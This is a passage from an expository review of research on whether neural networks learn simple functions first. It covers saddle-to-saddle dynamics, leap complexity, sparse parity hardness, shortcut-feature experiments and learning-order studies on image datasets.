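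The first result is that saddles of small networks reappear inside larger ones. Suppose a one-unit network has reached its best fit, and we add a second unit with zero weights. The second unit contributes nothing to the output. The gradient on its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and the gradient on its outgoing weights is proportional to its output, so both gradients are zero. The larger network therefore stalls at the same function as the smaller one, even if two units could fit the data better.

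The second result concerns the paths between saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long stretch of training. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the network starts near zero, behaves like a one-unit network until it stalls at a one-unit solution, and then behaves like a two-unit network.

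Zhang and colleagues define the complexity of a function as the smallest number of units the architecture needs to express it. For linear networks this number is the rank, and for ReLU networks it corresponds to the number of kinks in the function. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters called kernels across an image, it is the number of kernels. For attention models, which include language models, it is the number of attention heads, the parts that combine information from different positions in the input.

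They found two mechanisms that make units or components arrive one at a time. Unequal signal strengths cause this in networks whose units are linear in their incoming weights, as in the example above. Chance differences between the starting weights cause it in networks whose units are quadratic in those weights. The simplest version of the quadratic case is dv/dt = v², which has the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second has only reached about 0.002. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 500 for reasons unrelated to the target.

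The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations. When all the signal strengths were equal, linear networks lost every plateau but the first and then jumped straight from zero to full rank. In a simplified attention model with quadratic units, equal strengths only shortened the plateaus. Adding heads also shortened the attention model's plateaus, since random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them. Widening the linear network had little effect.

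The unit of complexity changes with the architecture, so simplicity is still relative to some extent, as it was under the order-based definition. A quadratic network can express x² with a single unit but can't express |x| with any number of them. A ReLU network can express |x| with two units but would need infinitely many for x². So x² is the simpler function for the quadratic network, and |x| is simpler for the ReLU network. Description lengths in two programming languages differ by at most a constant, but no constant limits the disagreement between these two architectures.

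But the smallest number of units, unlike learning time, depends only on the function and the architecture, and one can work it out without a training run. Zhang and colleagues also use the theory to conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. These networks start by growing rank-one weights, but such weights don't generally define a path on which the network behaves like a one-unit network. The result is best read as a finding about several architectures, each with its own stated measure of simplicity. It doesn't support the claim that networks in general learn simple functions first unless the claim specifies which architecture's units are counted.

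The appropriate measure of simplicity may even change with network depth. Zhang and colleagues analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proposes bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which a function can pass all its information. A function of one variable with a thousand kinks has a bottleneck rank of one, because its single input already carries everything. It is as simple as possible by this measure, even though it is very complex by the number of kinks. Bantzis and colleagues proved that the fastest way out of the first saddle has nearly rank-one weights in the deeper layers. They conjecture that the bottleneck rank then rises step by step.

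### Leap complexity

A theory can also predict learning time from the way the parts of a target build on one another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, considered inputs made of d independent coin tosses, each recorded as +1 or −1. The target depends on only a few of them, and the network has to find out which. Two possible targets are

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

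g(x) = x₁x₂x₃

The formula for f is longer and contains g as its last term, but f is faster to learn. f averages +1 over inputs with x₁ = +1 and −1 over those with x₁ = −1, so x₁ alone correlates with the target and gradient descent can find it. Once the network uses x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ easier to find, and the last term then makes x₃ easier to find. The average of g is zero for every setting of any one or two inputs. No input helps predict g unless the network also uses the other two, so the network has to align with all three at once.

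Abbe and colleagues capture this with a number they call the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of inputs, list the products in some order, and count how many new inputs each product adds, meaning inputs that no earlier product contained. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, under the ordering that makes this number as small as possible. Each product in f adds one new input, so f has a leap of 1. The only product in g adds three, so g has a leap of 3.

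They conjecture that online SGD, which uses a fresh example at every step, needs about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps. Each step takes about d operations per unit, so the total time is about d^max(leap, 2). Both estimates ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and the conjecture excludes a negligible set of coefficients.

| | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 3 | 1 |
| Degree | 3 | 3 |
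| Leap | 1 | 3 |
| Conjectured number of steps | d | d² |
| Conjectured total time | d² | d³ |

With 1,000 inputs, these rates give roughly a thousand steps for the long formula and a million for the short one. Neither the number of terms nor the degree predicts the difference. Degree does predict how many examples kernel methods need. These methods fit a weighted combination of features fixed in advance, and they need on the order of d³ examples for both targets.

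In one simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units on 100 inputs. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first five, the first nine and the first fourteen inputs. The network learned these terms in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The product of nine inputs took about as long to learn as the product of five, as the leap predicts, because each added four new inputs.

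Abbe and colleagues proved only part of the conjecture. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, they proved the predicted rate for single products such as g and for some sums of nested products, but they had to modify SGD by training the first layer before the second and keeping the weights within bounds. The same three researchers had earlier proved that formulas built like f take about d steps to learn on coin-toss inputs.

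The leap is an independent measure in the sense that anyone can determine it from the formula. Abbe and colleagues arrived at it by studying how networks learn, but it gives definite predictions for formulas that no one has trained a network on. That doesn't establish that it measures simplicity. By the leap, f is simpler than g, although f includes g and has three times as many terms. If we measure simplicity by the length of the formula instead, gradient descent learns the more complex of these two functions faster.

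### Short to describe, slow to find

The gap between description length and learning time is widest for sparse parities, of which g is a small example. A sparse parity is the product of k inputs chosen from D coin tosses, so it is −1 when an odd number of the chosen inputs are −1. Describing one takes only a short program for multiplying inputs and a list of which inputs to multiply. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 inputs from 100, so 44 bits are enough to specify the choice.

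The theory of statistical queries explains why gradient descent is slow to find the right ones. In this model, a learner receives only averages of chosen quantities over the data, each with an error of up to a tolerance τ, and can't inspect individual examples. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) explains that gradients fit the model because the gradient of a loss is an average over the data. For squared error, the learner needs only averages of g(x)·y, the correlation between the label y and some function g of the input.

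The bound follows from a counting argument. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. For any function g with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation with g larger than τ. Zero is an acceptable answer to the query for all the others, so each answer of zero rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

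With a tolerance of 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 candidates, so finding a parity of 10 inputs among 100 can take about 1.7 × 10¹¹ queries. A weighted sum of all 100 inputs, with an arbitrary 8-bit weight for each, takes 800 bits to describe but is easy to learn, because a learner can find each weight from a single correlation. If simplicity means description length, the parity is much simpler than the weighted sum, even though it takes far longer to learn.

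The bound applies to learners that receive only noisy averages, and Abbe and colleagues point out that SGD on single examples isn't strictly such a learner. Parity is hard for methods that use correlations to search for the relevant inputs, but not for every method. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation about which inputs matter, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations with slightly more than D examples.

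Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measured this gap by network size. They count effective width, the number of independent directions needed to approximate all the hidden units' outputs to a given accuracy, so a thousand nearly identical units have an effective width of about one. In their model, the learner receives gradients with errors of up to τ and can't change its first layer if every gradient it receives is zero.

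If someone already knows which k inputs matter, a network with a number of units proportional to k can express the parity, however large D is. Singh and colleagues proved that discovering those inputs requires an initial effective width at least of order D^(k−2)τ². With a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights, they obtained a threshold of D^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors. Under this second threshold, for a parity of three inputs at a fixed tolerance, doubling D roughly quadruples the width needed for discovery, while the width needed to express the parity stays the same.

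More precise gradients can make up for a smaller width. Averaging over N fresh examples reduces the error to about 1/√N, so τ² is about 1/N, and width multiplied by N has to reach about D^(k−1). The result then becomes a statement about training time, but this version is exact only if the first layer stays fixed while the examples accumulate. Singh and colleagues use it as an approximation for the slow early phase of training. In their experiments on parities of three inputs, they added up the effective width over all steps until the network succeeded, and the total grew roughly as D². They tested only values of D from 5 to 11, and their estimates are upper bounds on the true effective width.

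A function that needs few units to express can thus still take a long time to learn. Even if training always ended at the function that needs the fewest units, we couldn't use the number of units to predict how long training would take.

### Starting weights, inputs and reused data

These predictions depend on their assumptions, and relaxing them can change the order of learning as well as its speed. In the linear network, both components started at 0.001. If the weaker one had started above about 0.112, the network would have half learned it before the stronger one. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random starting weights gradually shorten the plateaus, and that networks with large random starting weights generally don't move from saddle to saddle. With intermediate starting weights, the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, but in less distinct stages.

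The distribution of the inputs matters just as much. Suppose the coins are biased, so that each input is +1 three-quarters of the time. The product x₁x₂x₃ then has a covariance of 3/16 with each of its inputs, compared with zero for fair coins. The formula is the same, but each relevant input now gives some information about the product by itself, which removes the obstacle that made the product slow to learn. Abbe and colleagues assume fair coins or independent normal inputs, and leave other distributions to future work.

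Reusing the training data can also remove the obstacle. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained on targets that depend on one unknown direction in the input space. One target was z³ − 3z, where z is the input's position along that direction. For normally distributed inputs, this target has a leap of 3 and zero correlation with z. With 5,000 input dimensions and 15,000 examples per batch, gradient descent learned nothing about the direction when it used a fresh batch at each step. When it used the same batch twice, it reached a clear correlation with the direction in two steps.

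After the first step, the weights depend on the labels of those particular examples, so a second step on the same examples effectively transforms the labels. This can expose a signal hidden in the raw labels. For this target, the average of z times y is zero, but the average of z times y³ is 324. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes a related result by Chen and Meka, in which transforming the labels reduces the leap of any polynomial in a few relevant directions to at most 2. Transforming the labels doesn't help with parity, because parity labels take only two values and any transformation just shifts and rescales them.

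Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that with reused data, a target needs about d^max(leap/2, 1) examples, or d^1.5 for a leap of 3. Dandi and colleagues disproved this by showing that about d examples are enough for a large class of targets, whatever their leap. Their result doesn't affect the conjecture about fresh examples. It also doesn't extend to symmetric targets such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which has the same value at z and −z. Any transformation of its labels has the same symmetry and therefore zero correlation with z, so gradient descent can't find the direction in any fixed number of steps, even with reused batches. The leap therefore predicts learning time for training on fresh examples, but not for gradient descent in general.

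## Experiments on data built to contain an easy and a hard feature

Researchers can also avoid the circularity by building a dataset in which every training example contains two or more features that each predict the label. They decide before training which features are easy and which are hard. After training, they break the link between one feature and the label and check whether the network's accuracy drops.

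The experimenter defines "easy" before training, then checks which feature the trained network uses. The network could use the hard feature, or both, so the result isn't true by definition. It remains unclear whether the property the experimenter chose is really simplicity, and whether that property or the learning order causes the network's preference.

### Which feature the finished network uses

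Shah and colleagues built inputs of 50 numbers, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. In one dataset, a single threshold on the first number separates the classes, while along each of the other 49 the classes alternate in five bands. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces are needed to separate the classes, which doesn't depend on the order in which features are learned. The first number needs one piece and each of the others needs four.

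They tested which features a trained network used by randomising them. This meant replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, and leaving everything else alone, so the feature no longer carried information about the label. They then scored how well the network's outputs separated the two classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to about 0.5 when they randomised the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all 49 complex features together. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result, as did a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

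These networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

But the features differed in their correlation with the label as well as in their number of pieces. The single-cut feature's value correlates with the label, whereas a five-band feature is symmetric around zero and its value does not. Signal strength, which predicts the learning order in linear networks, therefore points to the same feature as the number of pieces. The same overlap exists in the theorem that Shah and colleagues proved, which shows that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on a single-cut feature and hardly at all on a three-band one. In the theorem's data, the three-band feature is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1, with equal chance, for the other, so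 it too has no correlation with the label.

Another of their datasets removes some of the overlap. It has one five-band feature and 49 seven-band features, all symmetric around zero. Shah and colleagues also chose the share of points in each band to give both classes the same variance, so neither a feature's value nor its square correlates with the label. The networks still used only the five-band feature, with the same scores of 0.5 and 1.0. This is better evidence that the number of pieces matters, though the cause could be something close to it, such as frequency, because seven bands in the same space are narrower than five.

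Each picture in their image dataset has a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks ignored the photograph, scoring 1.00 when the photograph was randomized and between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digit was randomized. This dataset is less exact than the others because Shah and colleagues called the digit simple by analogy and didn't count its pieces. The photograph was also a slightly weaker cue in practice, since one of the four networks reached only 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

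Hermann and Lampinen asked whether an untrained network can be used to predict which feature will be easier to decode after training. In their untrained networks, colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two features always went together, so that either one was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, and shape was much easier to decode than texture when those two were paired. The other feature in the pair was sometimes harder to decode than before training.

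The ranking from untrained networks, which depends on the architecture but not on learning order, therefore matched the outcome of both contests, in two architectures. However, coin tosses would match both outcomes a quarter of the time. The two architectures also ranked the features identically, so the experiment can't show whether the winner changes when the ranking does. Finally, decodability measures what information a network holds, which may differ from the information its answers depend on.

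### When the easy feature is less reliable

Preferring one of two equally reliable features doesn't lower accuracy on data like the training data, but Shah and colleagues also tested a case where the preference does. They added noise to the single-cut feature, so that it could give the right label at most 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-band features that were always right. The networks scored about 94% to 95% on new data and fell to chance when the noisy feature was randomised. Searching over step sizes, batch sizes and other training settings didn't help.

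These networks classified between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions to the noisy feature. This casts doubt on the claim that the final function is simple. A boundary that follows one of the seven-band features needs six linear pieces and classifies every example correctly. A single cut with small detours around the memorised exceptions presumably needs many more. If so, although the networks relied mainly on a simple feature, the function they learned was more complex by Shah and colleagues' own measure than one that fitted the training data at least as well.

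Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference using 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard, parity-like feature, which needs at least one hidden layer. They defined difficulty as the minimum complexity of a network that can extract the feature, so the definition again did not depend on learning order. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

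They trained on 256 examples, and a larger training set might have changed the result. Paren built features whose difficulty and reliability can be set separately, in any amount. Each feature is a string of d bits, and its answer is the parity of a hidden half of those bits. There are 70 possible halves for 8 bits and 12,870 for 16, so a longer string makes the feature less available. A second setting, α, controls the feature's predictivity, and both d and α are known before training.

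In one experiment, Paren combined an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits that was right 50% to 100% of the time. He trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers. With at least 80,000 examples, both learned to use the more reliable feature in every case. These networks therefore do not inevitably prefer the easier but less reliable feature, at least over this range of lengths.

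A harder test combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one strong feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures fitted almost all of the training data but struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 bits or more. When the weak features had only two bits each, this failure began when the strong feature reached 14 bits. That is surprising, because two-bit features are the most available and should be the most distracting. Possibly this is because five two-bit features add only 10 varying inputs, rather than the 30 added by five six-bit features, which leaves less random detail for the network to memorise. If so, changing a feature's length changes more than its availability.

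### Amplifying a feature without simplifying it

In most of these datasets, the easy feature is also simpler in some ordinary sense. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made a feature easier to use without simplifying it. Each of their examples has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Within each class, z_i follows a normal distribution with mean yμ_i and variance 1. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, so its predictivity is

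ρ_i = Pr(y = sign(z_i))

and the experimenter obtains any desired value by setting

μ_i = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ_i − 1)

where erf is the error function, a standard function for computing normal probabilities. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28.

The network never sees z_s and z_c directly. It receives 100 numbers, which combine the two features:

e_i = α_i w_i z_i

x = e_s + e_c

Here w_i is a random vector of length one, and α_i is the amplification, which sets how much the feature makes the input vary. The experimenter can also nest a feature by passing e_i through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it. A network trained on the data then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

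Hermann and colleagues held the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the core feature. They recorded how a trained network labelled 900 combinations of the shortcut value z_s and the core value z_c, and measured how closely the labels followed the sign of each. Because both features are informative, even an ideal classifier relies partly on the shortcut, so they subtracted its reliance from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias.

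When the shortcut and core features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the shortcut, which had been amplified. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. At an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. Linear models had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one.

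Amplifying a feature changes the size of its variation in the input but doesn't make the rule any simpler. The rule "answer +1 if z_s is positive" corresponds to a single flat cut through the 100-dimensional input, whether the amplification is 1 or 64. A network's preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show that the feature is simpler, because if it were, multiplying a feature by 64 would count as simplifying it.

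An image version gave the same result. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the hidden numbers determined their colours. The network over-relied on whichever object the experimenters made larger, even when that object's colour was less predictive. A rule for reading the colour of a large circle is the same length as a rule for reading the colour of a small square.

Unlike amplification, nesting makes a feature more complex in an ordinary sense, because a rule that uses the feature has to undo several nonlinear layers. When two features were equally amplified, the networks preferred the less nested one. Availability therefore covers at least two properties, high amplification and low nesting, and only low nesting resembles simplicity.

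Signal strength explains the effect of amplification better than simplicity does. In these data, a feature's correlation with the label is roughly α_iμ_i, so a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification has about 50 times the signal strength of the core feature. Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and found them more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger α_iμ_i. They proved that linear networks have no such bias. The ReLU result uses an approximation and assumes little variation within each class. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

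A linear network that starts from small weights should still learn the amplified feature first, as in the theory of Saxe and colleagues. But a smaller weight on that feature can cancel the amplification, so the best-fitting linear function makes the same predictions at any scale. Amplification should therefore affect when the network learns the feature, but not how much the network uses it after long enough training.

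The term "availability" can also become circular. Hermann and colleagues use it for whatever makes a model rely on a feature more than the feature's predictivity would justify. On photographs of land and water birds, they found that networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would, and concluded that the background was more available than the bird. That conclusion alone only renames the excess reliance. They then altered the backgrounds by shrinking them, removing patches or taking out the colour, and the networks became better at identifying birds with misleading backgrounds. This shows that these properties of the background affect how much the networks rely on it.

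Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define a feature's availability in terms of learning speed. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how gradient descent changes the outputs of a very wide network. The kernel splits the network's error into components, and the error in a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is time. A feature is more available the more closely it lines up with the components that have the largest eigenvalues, which are learned fastest. This definition makes it nearly automatic that networks learn available features early, but Lim and colleagues also asked how much influence each feature has after training.

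They answered this for linear networks trained on clusters of points. If the clusters' centres are perpendicular and lie at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

weight = π / (v + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue, and so the learning speed, is v + π. The relation between speed and final influence depends on v:

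| | Share of data | Learning speed | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.1, large cluster | 45% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| v = 0.1, small cluster | 5% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| v = 0.001, large cluster | 45% | 0.451 | 0.998 |
| v = 0.001, small cluster | 5% | 0.051 | 0.980 |

In the second pair, the network learns the large cluster's direction almost nine times as fast, yet the final weights are nearly equal. So even in this simple model, learning speed can't be used as a measure of final influence. The unequal weights in the first pair don't conflict with Hermann and colleagues' result for linear models, because they count reliance on a feature as bias only when it exceeds the ideal classifier's, and those weights belong to the best-fitting linear function.

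### Training the hard feature first

In nonlinear networks, learning order could still cause the preference for the easy feature. Once a network has learned an easy feature that predicts the label, it makes few errors, so gradient descent gets little signal for learning the hard feature. Shah and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, which a network could reach using only a perfectly predictive simple feature. Measuring how much the order contributes requires reversing it without changing the features.

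In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on an easy and a hard feature and measured how strongly the networks represented each one, rather than which one decided a label. Each network received 32 bits and had two separate outputs. The easy output copied one input bit, and the hard output gave the parity of four others. The networks had to learn both, and they reached perfect accuracy on new data for each.

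They then looked at the activity of the last hidden layer. For each feature, they calculated how much of the variation in that activity one could predict from the feature's value:

R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (total variance of the activity)

A feature that accounts for most of the variation has an R² near 1. In ordinary training, the network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and by the end it explained far more of the variation than the hard feature did.

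Lampinen and colleagues next trained the network until it had fully learned the hard feature, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated. Learning order therefore explained only part of the gap.

The rest of the gap may not reflect a preference for simplicity. A network can compute a parity through different sets of intermediate steps, so much of its activity may represent those steps and little of it the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variation was explained by the full pattern of the hard feature's inputs, which has 16 possible values for four bits. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it vanished when the network learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more than the easy feature did. They conclude that the original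 gap came partly from the order of learning and partly from the larger number of ways to represent a hard feature.

The reversal was incomplete because the easy feature was already present before training. A linear classifier could decode it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so the experimenters controlled only which feature the network learned to output first.

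How strongly a network represents a feature can also affect how much later classifiers rely on that feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activity of these networks to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied more on the easy one.

In one image experiment, the feature that networks learned first was not always the one they ended up representing most strongly, even without any special schedule. Networks learned to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, and all of them learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Colour was also the most strongly represented feature in the final pooling layer of plain convolutional networks, but in residual networks, which have extra connections that skip over layers, shape was. The result for residual networks was fragile,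 since they represented colour and texture more strongly than shape when the pictures contained three objects and the task included comparing them.

Even if the definition of "easy" excludes learning order, learning speed can still affect the result if the experimenter stops every run at the same step. Paren trained a transformer on an 18-bit parity with 80,000 examples. After 10,000 steps, it was right 50.1% of the time on new data, no better than guessing. When allowed up to 100,000 steps, it was right every time. Someone who looked only at the shorter run might conclude that the transformer was biased against the function, when it hadn't learned it yet.

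The two architectures also responded differently to Paren's settings. With 10,000 steps, the multilayer perceptron reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer managed 16 bits with 8,000 examples but got worse with more examples, and it failed above 10 bits when every example was new. In a comparison where the number of steps grew with the dataset, lower predictivity harmed the transformer less than the perceptron, but longer strings harmed the transformer more. A short, unreliable feature may therefore be easier than a long, reliable one for a transformer and harder for a perceptron.

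Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But his transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons, and he trained them with a different step size and different measures against overfitting. He cautions that the results reflect these choices as well as the architecture.

### Two functions that fit almost equally well

Most of these experiments compare features, whereas the claim about the final function compares whole functions that fit the data equally well. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, came closer to testing that claim. They measured complexity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the function's answer if someone flipped them one at a time:

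I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, and the parity of four bits has a sensitivity of 4. Calculating sensitivity requires only the function's table of outputs, so the result doesn't depend on training.

Peters and colleagues calculated each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each bit with probability p before giving the string to the network. They wanted to know whether the network would learn the original function well enough to label clean strings. This is difficult because the best rule for noisy strings is often simpler than the original function.

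For example, suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and p is 0.3. Even if all three bits are 1 in the noisy string, the chance that they were all 1 in the clean string is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the best guess is always 0. That guess is wrong 12.5% of the time, while applying the original rule to the noisy bits is wrong 16.4% of the time. A network that learned to always answer 0 would have learned the simpler function, but so would a learner with no simplicity bias if it minimised its errors.

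Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but generally failed to learn the original functions. As the example shows, this could result from minimising errors, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a function for which the original rule and the best noisy rule make almost the same number of errors, although the noisy rule has much lower sensitivity. Transformers learned the low-sensitivity rule. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, learned neither rule and mostly memorised their training data. Peters and colleagues then changed the loss to reward sensitivity by subtracting λI[f], where I[f] is the sensitivity of the network's current function f. For a narrow range of λ, transformers learned the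 original rule.

This is stronger evidence for a bias in the final function than a contest between features provides, because the two rules fit the data almost equally well and the measure of complexity is independent. Changing the loss to act directly on sensitivity can also alter which rule the transformer learns. The LSTMs' behaviour shows that not every network trained on these data reaches the same outcome.

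Low sensitivity alone doesn't predict what transformers learn. In some runs, they learned the parity of four bits out of 20 from noisy strings, even though no function of four bits is more sensitive than parity. The random functions they failed to learn have an average sensitivity between 2.5 and 4, depending on the number of relevant bits. Parity differs from these functions because it is itself the rule that best fits the noisy data, so no rule with lower sensitivity fits better. A function's sensitivity matters relative to that of the alternatives that fit about as well.

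The trap experiment used only one function, and the low-sensitivity rule may have fitted the noisy data slightly better than the original function did. It could not have fitted worse, because it was by definition the best possible rule for that data. Peters and colleagues note that for some functions, the best rule for the noisy data is more sensitive than the original. If transformers still learned the less sensitive original in such a case, despite its slightly worse fit, then better fit could not explain the result.

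## Measurements of learning order on standard datasets

Nobody designed the features in standard photograph datasets, so researchers have no list of simple and complex features to compare with the order in which a network learns them. Some researchers record which examples a network gets right early in training. Others compare the partly trained network with something whose complexity they can fix beforehand, such as a linear classifier.

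### Examples that networks fit early

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits for one epoch (one pass through the training data). They repeated this 100 times, each time with new random weights and a new order of examples, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

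If all examples were equally hard and the average accuracy were 90%, the network would classify each example correctly in about 90 of the 100 runs. The count would rarely fall below 81 or rise above 99 by chance. When Arpit and colleagues replaced the images with noise, the counts roughly followed this pattern. With real digits, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and misclassified others just as consistently.

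This is a real finding, because we would not expect a learner that memorised each example separately to find some of them consistently easier. But "easy" here means that networks fit the example within the first epoch, so saying that networks learn easy examples first is circular. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that simple patterns explain the easy examples, but they don't identify those patterns or measure how simple they are.

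Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many networks with the same architecture and calculated, after each epoch, the share of them that classified a given image correctly. If the networks learned independently, these shares would cluster around the average accuracy. If they all learned the images in the same order, an image's share would jump from 0 to 1 when the networks learned it. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, they trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network. After a few epochs, most shares were close to 0 or 1.

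They then averaged each image's share over all epochs, so that images learned earlier scored higher, and compared the scores between groups of networks. The correlation was 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50s and 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design. It was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network that makes nearly twice as many errors. Groups trained on different random parts of a dataset also learned the same test images in almost the same order.

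Different copies of a network do not always learn examples in the same order. Hacohen and colleagues built a dataset of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes that differed in orientation and colour. Networks learned to classify the patches, but different copies learned them in different orders. Networks that learned to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points showed no common order at all.

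Shuffling the labels of real photographs had a similar effect. Hacohen and colleagues used a score that is 0 when every share is 0 or 1, and 2 when the shares form a bell curve. For 100 small convolutional networks trained on photographs of small mammals, the score stayed at or below 0.22 with the true labels and at or above 1.07 with shuffled ones. The images were the same, so an image's place in the order doesn't depend on its appearance alone.

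The order also depends on the learning method. AdaBoost builds a classifier by adding weak classifiers one at a time, giving more weight to the examples the earlier ones got wrong. Hacohen and colleagues ran it with up to 100 linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of convolutional networks. When AdaBoost received features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, its accuracy rose a great deal, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

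The AdaBoost result counts against one explanation of the shared order, that networks first learn the images a linear rule can classify. If that explanation were right, AdaBoost should learn roughly the same images first, because it starts with a single linear classifier. Hacohen and colleagues also trained convolutional networks without nonlinear operations, and these did learn roughly the same early images as ordinary networks. Convolution or gradient descent may therefore matter more than linearity. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different photographs and AdaBoost's reweighting affects the order in which it learns images.

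### Why a shared order is not evidence of simplicity

The shared order partly answers the objection that an order-based definition changes with every detail of the setup. On standard photo datasets, at least, the ranking of examples hardly depends on the random seed and depends only moderately on the architecture. But a shared order shows only that the runs have a common cause, which need not be simplicity. Most people who learn English master "is" and "are" early because these words are so common, even though "to be" is the most irregular verb in the language.

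Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, propose a similar explanation for networks. They measured each image's loss early in training, averaged it over ten runs, and called the 10% of images with the lowest loss easy and the 10% with the highest loss hard. Different convolutional networks largely agreed on both groups. The easy images looked alike, whereas the hard ones were varied. Averaging 500 hard pictures of horses gave a more uniform image than averaging 500 easy or randomly chosen ones.

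They suggest that the easy images are the typical ones. Suppose a dataset has 90 pictures of white dogs and 10 of black dogs. The pictures of white dogs produce similar changes to the weights, which add up to roughly nine times the changes from the pictures of black dogs. The network therefore learns to recognise white dogs first, even though the rule for recognising them need not be simpler than the rule for black dogs. In Lim and colleagues' model, a network also learned the direction of a large cluster faster than that of a small one.

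Kishida and Nakayama present this as an extension of Arpit and colleagues' conjecture. They still think networks start with simple patterns, but add that the make-up of the dataset affects which patterns those are. They didn't test this directly by varying the proportions of typical and unusual images. If black dogs became easy once they outnumbered white ones, prevalence would explain the learning order without any change in the complexity of either rule.

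Their results also show that the ranking changes a lot during training. On CIFAR-10, they compared the easiest tenth of images at the start of training with the easiest tenth at the end. The overlap was 24% for a DenseNet and 13% for a ResNeXt, another convolutional design, when chance would give 10%. If "simple" meant "low loss", most images that were simple for these networks early in training would no longer be simple at the end.

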